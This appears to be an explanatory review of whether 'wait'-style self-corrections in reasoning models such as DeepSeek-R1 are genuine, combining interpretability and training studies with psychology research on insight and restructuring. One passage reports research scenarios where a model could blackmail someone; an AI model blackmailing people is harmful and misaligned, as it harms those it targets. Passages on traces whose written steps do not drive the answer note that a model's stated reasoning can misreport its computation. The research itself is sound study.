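# Is self-correction in reasoning models genuine or stylistic, judged by insight research?

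## What is a self-correction moment, and what would make it genuine?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first to become widely known. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and let users read its full reasoning, which OpenAI had not allowed with o1. The text before the final answer is called the trace. On hard problems, a trace can run to thousands of words and often includes remarks such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me double-check", which are called markers. A self-correction moment is a passage in which the model writes that it is reconsidering, whether or not anything changes afterwards.

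Researchers disagree about how often anything changes when a reasoning model appears to correct itself. A person who stops in the middle of a sum and mutters "wait" has usually noticed something. A language model learns from human writing in which people say "wait" at such points, so it could produce the word even when nothing has gone wrong in its own computation. The word could also mark a real second look. A reader can't tell which from the trace, because the words are the same in both cases.

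### How a model writes a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the question and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities, so the same question can produce a different trace each time. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that every token depends on all the earlier ones, which makes the computation hard to break into parts.

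A model's probabilities for the next token can be almost entirely concentrated on one candidate or spread over many. Entropy measures this spread. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. With logarithms to base 2, a 97% to 3% split between two tokens gives about 0.2 bits, and an even split among four gives 2 bits. Researchers use high entropy as a sign of uncertainty. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler, related measure, the average probability of each sentence, and found that self-reflective sentences tended to have lower probability than sentences restating the facts of a puzzle. A low probability for "Wait, is that possible?" means that the model could easily have written something else at that point, but it doesn't show that the model was unsure of the answer.

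Reinforcement learning on checkable answers turns an ordinary language model into one that writes long reasoning traces. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 complete outputs for each training question. A program checks each final answer, against the known solution in mathematics or by running tests in programming, and rewards correct ones. Outputs also earn a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) stress in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that nothing in the reward constrains the reasoning itself.

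Each output's "advantage" is then its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes outputs with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable.

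Every token in an output shares one advantage, so if a successful trace contains the word "wait", training reinforces that word as much as the line that found the answer. It can strengthen a useful habit of checking, but it can also reinforce a phrase that merely tends to appear in successful traces.

### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The dispute goes back to a single unexpected passage that researchers found in a trace from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained this research model before R1 by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. During training, its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its outputs grew longer, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

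The problem asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, for a > 1. The model squared both sides twice and got a fourth-degree equation, x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. Some lines later it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back to the beginning.

DeepSeek's researchers inferred that the model had learned to think longer about a problem by re-evaluating its first approach. They took the passage as evidence that a model with the right incentives will develop problem-solving strategies that nobody taught it, and described it as an aha moment for themselves as well as the model.

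The printed excerpt is weak evidence for this. After the exclamation, the model squares both sides of the original equation, as it had at the start, and proposes to square them again. The excerpt ends there, before any answer. A better route is to treat the fourth-degree equation as a quadratic in a, which gives a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x. Only the first yields a valid solution, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. Switching to that view would have changed how the solver represents the problem, but the excerpt shows no such switch. Psychologists call this kind of change restructuring and often look for it after an impasse, when a solver has run out of useful moves.

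In *Nature* that September, Guo and colleagues described the aha moment as a sudden increase, during training, in the use of the word "wait". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that ten reflective words, including "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common over training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. However, at about step 8,200 the team also doubled the maximum output length, and both length and accuracy jumped, so part of the late spike may come from longer outputs having more room for every word. A word count also cannot show whether the reconsidering accomplished anything. By early February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues were already questioning, in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, whether the training had created the behaviour at all.

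### Compared with what?

Judging whether a self-correction moment meaningfully changes what the model goes on to compute requires comparing what follows the reconsideration with what would have followed without it, or with neutral words in its place. Showing that the later computation changed is not enough, because every token, whether "wait" or a comma, becomes part of the input for all later tokens and so changes the computation.

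Bogdan and colleagues estimate how much a sentence affects the final answer by resampling. They let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they keep only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with something clearly different in meaning. They then measure how much the final answers differ between the two sets. The method has become a reference point, although their main analysis covers only 20 traces on ten hard mathematics questions.

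Other researchers keep the text fixed and swap one word. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) placed either "Wait," or the filler "Next," after a correct step and compared what followed. AI judges saw more revision after "Wait,", but the experiment was inconclusive. The automatic detector of changed values failed its own check, in which a second rater confirmed only 5 of 50 flagged changes. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark built on picture-and-word puzzles, starts paired runs from the same point of conflict. It varies whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning and whether an independent search for candidate answers supports the later reasoning. This helps separate the effect of a second look from the effect of trying more answers.

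*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model will often write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so removing a reconsideration requires resampling repeatedly until the idea stays out. In test scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern that were written by a human or taken from another context changed the outcome little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. An experimenter who inserts "wait" and sees no effect may therefore have measured the model's response to a foreign sentence, and learned little about its own reconsiderations.

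### Four tests on one sum

Even with the right comparison, "genuine" can mean at least four things. Take an invented trace for the problem 48 × 25:

> 40 × 25 is 1,000 and 8 × 25 is 160, so the total is 1,160. Wait, let me reconsider. 25 is a quarter of 100, so this is 4,800 divided by 4, which is 1,200. The answer is 1,200.

An accuracy test checks whether the reconsideration improves the answer. An approach test checks whether the model changes its method, a belief test checks whether the answer it holds internally changes, and a use test checks whether it relies on the written correction to reach its final answer. None of these tests measures whether a model has feelings or experiences surprise when it writes "wait", so a system with no inner life could pass all four. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls traces "thoughts" without assuming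 that they resemble human thoughts.

**Accuracy.** To test whether the "wait" passage improves accuracy, we can have the model finish 100 times with the passage in place and 100 times with other text there instead. If it gets 90 right with the passage and 50 without, the passage helped. If it gets 90 right either way, perhaps because it would have caught the slip in the next line anyway, the passage fails the accuracy test, even though it visibly corrected 1,160 to 1,200.

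**Approach.** A reasoning shift is a point where a trace abandons one approach for a different one. The sample trace passes this test because the model stops splitting 48 into 40 and 8 and instead treats 25 as a quarter of 100. If the model had written "Wait, 8 × 25 is 200, not 160", the answer would have improved just as much, but the approach would not have changed. Such a repair is useful and can pass the accuracy test, but it fails this one. A model that switches to the quarter-of-100 method and then gets the division wrong passes this test but fails the accuracy test.

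*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines an aha moment as a shift in approach that meets three conditions. Earlier saved versions of the model must have consistently failed the problem, they must have rarely shifted approach on it, and the current version must be right more often in traces with a shift than in its traces overall. This definition excludes corrected slips and harmful changes of method, so a model with few aha moments could still correct many ordinary errors.

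Many real passages pass neither test. Marjanović and colleagues reprint a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 calculates the total fibre in a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model reaches 3 almost at once, then reconsiders the meaning of "half that much" three times and gets 3 each time. The researchers call this rumination and distinguish it from longer cycles in which the model breaks the problem down in a new way. Wording is also unreliable because a model can correct itself without the usual phrases. Yang and colleagues describe a replication of DeepSeek's training in which the model did so without any human-sounding exclamations.

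"Belief" here is shorthand for the answer that researchers can extract from a model at a given point, whatever the trace shows. They mainly do this in two ways. They can force an answer by cutting the trace short and making the model reply at once. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads information, such as the coming answer, from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both methods on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. On easy questions that mostly required recall, they could often extract the final answer near the start of the trace, long before it was clear from the text.

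One test is to cut the sample trace just before "Wait" and force an answer. If the forced answer is 1,160 there and becomes 1,200 after the line about quarters, the belief has changed. If it is already 1,200 before "Wait", the model had the right answer available while it was writing the wrong one, and the written change of approach came with no change of belief. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly sorts markers by whether they come before or after the jump in the probability of the answer. Those before the jump are "rethink" waits, and those after it, typically double-checks, are "recall" waits.

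A forced answer captures only what the model can produce immediately, so the belief test can miss a real correction when it begins. Bogdan and colleagues followed a model that had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which was leading it to 20 because it overlooked a leading zero. At its thirteenth sentence it turned to converting the number to decimal, which led it to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed that the chance of a correct answer rose sharply at that sentence. Forced answers at the same point missed the rise, because the model had planned the conversion but not yet done it.

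An experimenter can test whether the model relies on the correction by altering it. In the sample trace, the experimenter could change 4,800 to 4,900, adjust the result to 1,225, and force an answer. If the model answers 1,225, it was following the line. If it answers 1,200, it got the answer from somewhere else, and the line may be a decorative step, meaning one with almost no causal effect on the answer.

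Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turn this into a score that combines necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how much the probability of the model's original answer changes when they slightly alter the numbers in one step and leave the earlier steps intact. Sufficiency is how much it changes when they alter that step after already altering the numbers in all the earlier ones. The score is the average of the two absolute values, and they treat a step that scores 0.005 or less as contributing minimally.

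They also steer the model, which means adding a direction to its activations to change its behaviour. The direction is the average activation on high-scoring steps minus the average on low-scoring ones. If the model ignored an error planted in a step but adopts it when the direction is added, steering has made the model use that step.

The sufficiency half of the score matters most for double-checks. Suppose the model had multiplied correctly the first time, then written "wait", tried the quarter-of-100 method and got 1,200 again. Its accuracy and belief would not change. Altering only the check might lower the probability of 1,200 from 0.98 to 0.97, so its necessity is 0.01. But if the earlier lines contain errors, the probability of 1,200 might be 0.85 with the check intact and 0.25 with it altered. Sufficiency is then 0.60 and the score is 0.305. In real examples from Zhao and colleagues,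 the model ignored one self-check after they had corrupted the numbers before it, and followed another back to the correct answer.

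## Where does the word "wait" come from, and does it signal an error?

In a February 2025 pilot study, Liu and colleagues found that most of the families of base models they tested already wrote phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". DeepSeek's researchers had credited reinforcement learning with the reflective language of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If they were right, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, should show little of it. The study covered several families, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3, and only Llama did not write such phrases. Each model answered 500 mathematics questions eight times at each of ten randomness settings, for a total of 40,000 responses per model. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their count because a base model may write it in rambling text where nothing is reconsidered.

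Liu and colleagues then read responses from one of the Qwen models and found that its reflections confirmed a correct answer, fixed a wrong one, changed a correct answer to a wrong one (in one case 12 became 4), or went round in circles without reaching a valid answer. They called the last two "superficial self-reflection". In a smaller Qwen model, most reflective phrases appeared in responses that ended in a wrong answer. This is weak evidence that the phrases were useless, because the same model, with the same prompt format, got only 33% of similar questions right in the group's later tests, so phrases scattered at random would also have appeared mostly in wrong responses.

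In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. Until step 88, the model mostly learned the format, and its responses got shorter. After that, it made more attempts per response, and its reward and response length both rose. They interpreted this as reinforcement learning turning superficial reflection into effective reflection.

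They had not yet tested the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. In March, Liu, Chen and colleagues ran that model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 questions and found "Aha!" and "wait" in its responses (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). On a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave a correct formula. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports the same kind of behaviour even earlier, during pre-training. When researchers gave a model its own incorrect reasoning followed by "Wait,", it could respond that it had got the problem wrong.

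### Tracing the word through training

*Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. The researchers counted how often each of 120 released or final models wrote "wait" per 1,000 tokens, mainly on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. They treated a rate below 0.05 as near absent.

The main comparison covers 18 runs in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. In one of those, Open-Reasoner-Zero at 32 billion parameters went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Part of that gain came from a prompt format that the base model handled badly, but accuracy also rose without "wait" in runs with smaller gains.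 The models did not switch to "hmm" or "hold on" either. In the researchers' own runs, nearly all the reflective sentence openers at the end of training were "however".

The exception was a run that started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training with a recipe called General-Reasoner, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." With the same recipe, the 14-billion-parameter base reached 0.04, just under the threshold. The researchers suspect that the smaller model had already picked up a tendency to write the word from Qwen3's pre-training data. If so, even this run brought out an existing tendency, but they could not check because Alibaba has not disclosed whether the data included reasoning traces.

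The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-3 from every stage of training, so researchers can trace when "wait" became common. The word occurred at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout pre-training on general text, but 4.03 times after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's technical report, explains that its developers included reasoning traces in mid-training to prepare the model for later training. Traces made up about 8% of the stage's 100 billion tokens, and many came from existing reasoning models. The timing is consistent with the model learning the word from those traces, but no one repeated the training without them, so other data in the same stage could have contributed. The word also did not always signal reconsideration. Human annotators judged 15 of 27 uses after mid-training to be reflective.

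Fine-tuning on traces had much the same effect. Developers trained 14 models this way from base models that did not use "wait", and 13 of the resulting models began using it. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, seldom wrote "wait" and instead opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps". NVIDIA had trained it on responses from a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted errors in the answers of several reasoning models and recorded the first word each wrote next. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 most often began with "But" on both of the harder problem sets. The NVIDIA model seems to have learned to open sentences with "but" from DeepSeek-R1's responses.

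Reinforcement learning can make a model that already writes "wait" use it more often. OLMo-3 RL-Zero, which the institute trained directly from the OLMo-3 base, rose from 4.9 uses per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. Xiaomi's MiMo rose from 4.95 to 6.62 under similar training. This could also explain the spike in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, since its base model already wrote "wait", although nobody has published how often the base model did so. However, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value when the researchers ran their own version of DeepSeek's algorithm for 400 steps from the same OLMo-3 base, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

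They also trained a small Qwen model to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not occur once in about 3.1 million tokens, although they had predicted that this training would amplify it. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% over the same steps.

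Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and received no reward, so training might have removed "wait" by favouring short answers. The researchers repeated the run with a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. "Wait" again almost disappeared, even from responses that finished within the limit, and accuracy still rose, from 43.9% to 68.2%. So the model could improve without the word, though it may still have checked its work in other ways.

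### The injected-error test

These histories explain how a model comes to write "wait", but not whether the word carries any information. People learn to say "ouch" from other people, and it is still a good sign that something hurts. A learned "wait" could be informative in the same way.

To test this, the researchers took the correct opening steps of a solution to each problem and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether it wrote a marker within the next two sentences. They counted a marker after the faulty version as a hit and one after the correct version as a false alarm.

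Both rates matter. A model that writes "wait" after every step would catch every error, but the word would mean nothing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates how well an alarm discriminates from how readily it goes off. With HR for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)]

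The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when the marker is equally common after faulty and clean steps, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion, c, is positive when the marker appears rarely and negative when it appears often.

At the last OLMo-3 RL-Zero checkpoint, "wait" followed 73.7% of the openings with an error and 25.4% of those without one. Since z(0.737) is about 0.63 and z(0.254) is about −0.66, d′ is 0.63 + 0.66 = 1.29, and c is close to 0. The likelihood ratio is 73.7 / 25.4 = 2.9, so "wait" was 2.9 times as likely after an opening with an error as after one without. The table compares these values with those of the base model.

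| | OLMo-3 base | Last RL-Zero checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after a clean opening | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion c | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood ratio when "wait" appears | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Likelihood ratio when it does not | 0.66 | 0.35 |

Before any reinforcement learning, the base model already wrote "wait" more than twice as often after errors as after correct steps, so the word carried information about errors. Training made it more sensitive to errors, but also more frequent after correct steps. The researchers had predicted more false alarms with no gain in sensitivity, because they expected "wait" to become a habit, as words often do when they turn into grammatical markers in human languages. Their planned measure, which counted any revision marker and not only "wait", also rose, from a d′ of 0.57 to 1.09.

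Training mainly made the absence of "wait" a better sign that a step is correct. Suppose that half of all steps contain an error. If "wait" appears, the chance of an error rises to 70% for the base model and 74% for the trained one. If it doesn't appear, the chance falls to 40% for the base model and 26% for the trained one.

Errors are much rarer in ordinary use, so "wait" is weaker evidence of one. If one step in twenty is wrong, only about 13% of the trained model's "waits" would follow an error. Many of its extra uses look like false alarms. On one problem that both versions solved, the base version wrote "wait" 10 times, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The trained model wrote it 36 times, and some of those only restated a correct value, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

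The pattern also varies with the training recipe. In two OLMo models that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, sensitivity changed little, from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter one. How well a "wait" signals an error therefore depends on the model and its stage of training.

Other evidence suggests that models learn the habit of correcting errors along with the word "wait". Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. On grade-school problems, a Llama model that had not been trained on reasoning traces reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 1.9% of the time when it was in the model's own answer. After fine-tuning on 5,306 short reasoning traces, the model recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own answers. Over 98% of the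 traces were not about mathematics, so they are very unlikely to have taught it the arithmetic.

When Tsui added only the word "Wait" after the error, the average accuracy of 14 models without reasoning training rose from 18.3% to 79.6% on these problems. "But" and "However" raised it to about 61%. Part of each gain may come from making the model continue, because models tend to stop after giving an answer.

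These results all concern errors that someone else wrote, and a model's own errors are harder for it to spot. Tsui also collected mistakes that small models had made and failed to correct, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models fixed only 4% to 11% of them. *Inherited, Not Invented* tested only planted arithmetic slips, which may stand out more than a mistaken assumption would, so the d′ of 1.29 probably overstates how well "wait" tracks a model's natural mistakes.

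The evidence on origins is also limited. The lineages differ in both data and training recipe, and each series of released checkpoints comes from a single training run. The reinforcement-learning runs all used English mathematics problems and open models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports emergent reasoning from the same kind of training at a trillion parameters, but it doesn't count how often the base model wrote "wait", so it can't show whether training introduced the word or made it more frequent. The question is also getting harder to study, because all four base models the researchers tested from Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 family already write "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens.

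### Can software recognise a revision?

Deciding whether a sentence revises anything takes judgement, and researchers often leave that to another language model. *Inherited, Not Invented* compared two such judges with a panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training. The panel labelled 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base and a late RL-Zero checkpoint without knowing which model had written them. The estimated share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% in the checkpoint by the panel's labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by the main AI judge's labels.

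The judge had mistaken many of the base model's ordinary sentences for revisions. A routine accuracy check might have missed this, because the judge's agreement with the panel on individual sentences was respectable, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second AI judge got the direction right, with a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%. The human figures are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 36.0% for the late checkpoint.

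Liu and colleagues had a similar problem in 2025. Their keyword search flagged a response that told the reader to increase a number "and check again", which was a step in the method. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they used as a judge, flagged a response that tried 496, saw that it was not a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492. They therefore counted a response as reflective only when both methods agreed. This removes many false positives, but it also discards any real reconsideration that uses none of the listed phrases.

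## How do psychologists identify impasse and restructuring?

Psychologists study insight with puzzles that people have the knowledge to solve but often get stuck on. One of them is a false equation in Roman numerals, laid out in matchsticks:

> III = III + III

The task is to make the equation true by moving a single stick. Solvers usually start with the numerals, because in school arithmetic the numbers change and the signs stay the same. But no move among the numerals works. The left side equals 3 and the right side equals 6. Moving a stick from right to left makes them 4 and 5, moving one from left to right makes them 2 and 7, and moving one between the two numerals on the right leaves them at 3 and 6. Taking the upright stick from the plus sign and adding it to a numeral doesn't help either. A solver who has tried all these moves has reached an impasse.

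Nothing in the rules fixes the signs or limits an equation to one equals sign. A solver who drops both assumptions can lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, alongside the other one:

> III = III = III

Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, gave this problem to 20 students in Hamburg, and more than half failed to solve it within five minutes. On a second problem of the same kind, IV = IV + IV, the median time was 10 seconds. The experimenters had told students who ran out of time the answer to the first problem, so some had not worked out the trick themselves.

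### Why solvers get stuck and what frees them

The Gestalt psychologists, who began studying such puzzles in the early twentieth century, thought of a solution as a change in how the problem looks. Wolfgang Köhler described it as the perceptual field reorganising itself into a more balanced state. Karl Duncker wrote that moments of sudden comprehension are always moments of sudden restructuring. The Gestalt view fits the matchstick problem, where the solver comes to see a plus sign as two separate sticks, and implies that the change should come all at once. But, as Knoblich and colleagues object, it can't explain why some problems take so much longer than others.

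In Stellan Ohlsson's more specific account, representational change theory, past experience shapes how a solver first represents a problem, and that representation determines which moves come to mind. If none of those moves works, the solver reaches an impasse. Repeated failure then changes the representation without any deliberate decision, and new moves become available.

Knoblich and colleagues tested two ways this could happen. In constraint relaxation, the solver drops an assumption about which moves are allowed. They predicted that an assumption about the whole equation would be harder to drop than one about a single number. In chunk decomposition, the solver breaks a familiar pattern into parts. They predicted that this would be harder when the parts mean nothing alone. VII is easy to split because each upright stick is also the numeral I, but half of an X is just a slanted stick.

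| Problem in the first set | Solution | What the solver must change | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers | 40 s | 33 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and a sign | 155 s | 38 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | A sign and the form of the equation | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | A number, by breaking up the X | 140 s | 42 s |

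The first three rows follow the predicted order for assumptions. The equations in the first and last rows both require changing only numbers, so the difference between them reflects how hard it is to break up the X. In the second set, which used new equations of the same four types, the differences largely disappeared. The theory predicts this, because an assumption that a solver has dropped should stay dropped. In a later experiment, the equations started with two equals signs. This removed the difficulty that came from assumptions, but the X was as hard to break up as before.

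Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon proposed in 1990 that people escape an impasse by searching, first among the moves that their current view of the problem allows and then, when that fails, for a different view. Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling insight as a creative domain*, describe the method as noticing invariants, the parts of a problem that stay the same across attempts. A solver who noticed that every failed attempt had kept the plus sign would have a reason to try changing it. On this account, anything that draws attention to an unchanged feature should shorten the impasse.

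James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle attributed impasse to wrong moves that look good. In their progress-monitoring theory, solvers choose moves that seem to bring them close enough to the goal, and look for new kinds of move only when no such moves remain. Their main example was the nine-dot problem, in which the solver must join a three-by-three grid of dots with four connected straight lines. Each line must cover an average of 2.25 dots. A line along the top row covers three, which leaves six dots for three lines, or two per line. Lines down the right side and back along the bottom cover two more each, but the last line can reach only one of the two remaining dots. Because so many openings look this promising, few people consider extending a line beyond the grid, and only about 5% solve the problem within ten minutes.

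The two theories make different predictions about matchstick arithmetic. If solvers look for the move that makes the most progress, a large number on one side of the equation should draw their attention to the source of the mismatch. Representational change theory gives no reason to expect the numbers' size to matter. Ormerod and MacGregor (2020), in *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, tested this with problems whose solution has two equals signs. When the numbers were small, 4 of 32 people succeeded, compared with 21 of 34 when the problem contained LI (51).

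Ormerod and MacGregor conclude that solvers follow cues to progress and don't need to relax any constraints. Their results only partly support this. When the equation already had two equals signs and solvers had to remove one, 23 of 32 people solved the small-number version, so the unfamiliar form of the solution was clearly a large obstacle. A large number can direct a solver to the right stick, but the solver still has to accept an odd-looking equation as the answer.

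### Measuring restructuring apart from success

A correct answer is poor evidence of restructuring, because people can solve VI = VII + I by trying one numeral after another without changing how they see the problem, and can still fail after seeing it differently. In *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019) gave 61 students five minutes to solve VI = VI + VI, then told those who were stuck that the signs could change too. These students looked at the signs much more after the hint, but only two of them found the answer within 20 seconds. Even after a second hint and four extra minutes, a fifth of all participants had not solved it.

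Researchers therefore try to track how people represent a problem while they work on it, for example by asking them to rate parts of the problem repeatedly. In 1994, Durso, Rea and Dayton had people rate how closely pairs of words in a word puzzle were related. On average, people gradually rated the pairs that mattered for the solution as more closely related as they got closer to solving the puzzle. But the average would also rise gradually if each person's ratings changed abruptly at a different time.

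Cushen and Wiley avoided this problem in 2012 by examining each solver separately. Their participants had to turn a triangle of circles upside down by moving a few of them, and repeatedly rated how important each circle was. According to Bilalić and colleagues, 68% of the rating patterns were sudden and 32% gradual. In *Closing the Gap*, Danek, Williams and Wiley showed people 18 magic tricks three times each and asked them to rate verbs that might describe the method, one of which implied the solution. Of the correct solutions, 14% followed a sudden pattern and 10% a gradual one. Most of the others were flat, falling or zigzag, and having only three ratings per trick makes it hard to distinguish sudden from gradual change. Repeated ratings can also reveal the solution by drawing attention to the important part.

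Eye movements don't have that drawback, since the solver only has to look at the problem. An impasse should show up as longer fixations, because a person with nothing left to try tends to stare. Restructuring should show up as a shift in gaze towards parts of the problem that the person had ignored.

Bilalić and colleagues divided each person's solving time into ten equal periods and measured how much of each period they spent looking at the plus sign. At first, everyone looked at the numerals over three times as much as at the signs. People who failed kept looking mostly at the numerals, while those who succeeded were already looking more at the plus sign about 60% of the way through. Of the 26 who solved the problem without hints, 14 shifted gradually and 7 suddenly, and the raters could not classify the other 5.

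This is good evidence that attention often shifts gradually, but weaker evidence that the solver's representation of the problem does. Bilalić and colleagues point out that a solver who suddenly realises that the signs can change may still need to try several ways of changing them, and would look at the plus sign more and more while doing so.

Statistical methods can also make a sudden change look gradual. *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* (2023), by the same group, shows that a standard analysis of variance, which fits smooth trends, places the start of an abrupt late jump too early. According to a note in the article, the sudden-shift data are simulated and the original data still show a gradual shift, although the conclusions read as if real solvers had shifted suddenly.

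### What people say while they solve

Speech is the human evidence that most resembles a model's trace. Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, recorded 189 adults thinking aloud as they worked on five matchstick problems, with four minutes for each. One group got problems that all needed the same kind of change, while the other got problems that each needed a different kind. Participants learned whether each attempt was right but never saw the solutions to problems they failed.

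In the group with repeated problem types, estimated accuracy rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the fifth. In the other group, it stayed between 32% and 39%. After their first success, people in the repeated-type group solved 84% of the remaining problems, compared with 44% in the other group. Solvers therefore carried over something specific to the problem type, as representational change theory predicts, and this time nobody had told them the answers.

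Their speech changed too. On the first problem they solved, people in both groups talked for a larger share of the time than on earlier problems and mentioned about two fewer candidate moves. A simple classifier could distinguish these recordings from those of earlier failures with 64% accuracy in the first group and 75% in the second, compared with 50% by chance. After that, speech kept changing only in the group with repeated problem types. Remarks that named the type of problem or compared it to an earlier one rose from 0.3% to 2.1% of what that group said.

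Nasvytis and Fan treat the first success as a stand-in for restructuring, so their results can't separate the two. For some participants, the first success came on a problem that requires changing only the numerals, which, by the usual theory, needs no restructuring. A simpler explanation for the drop in candidate moves is that failed problems ran for the full four minutes, which left more time to suggest moves. The rise in naming is more informative because it suggests that people put the trick into words mostly after using it.

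Talking may also interfere with insight. In *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993), Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported that people who had to put their thinking into words solved fewer insight problems, but did no worse on problems they could solve step by step. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) later found that talking did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on other problems, so the reason for the impairment is unsettled. Nasvytis and Fan had no silent group for comparison.

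If part of the process that leads to an insight is hard to put into words, a transcript can miss it, and a person may see the problem in a new way without saying so. The impairment from verbalizing may not carry over to reasoning models, because they learned to solve problems by writing and it isn't an extra task for them. But a model's trace could be incomplete in the same way, so a search for restructuring in models also needs measures that don't depend on what the model writes about itself.

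### Is insight a special process?

Researchers disagree about whether insight needs its own mechanism. *Intuition and Insight* classes Ohlsson's theory as a discontinuity model, in which an impasse must come before the representation can change. Ormerod and Ross think ordinary search may be enough. They point to PRODIGI, a computer model that Ormerod and others built on the progress-monitoring theory. When PRODIGI finds no move that makes enough progress, it compares its earlier moves, identifies properties that varied between them, such as line length, and tries new values for those properties. On the nine-dot problem this can produce a line that runs past the grid, although the program never derives the general rule that lines may leave the square.

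Ormerod and Ross report that PRODIGI comes close to human performance on this problem. However, its programmers gave it a list of properties to inspect that includes line length. People have to discover for themselves that length is worth varying, which may be what makes the problem hard.

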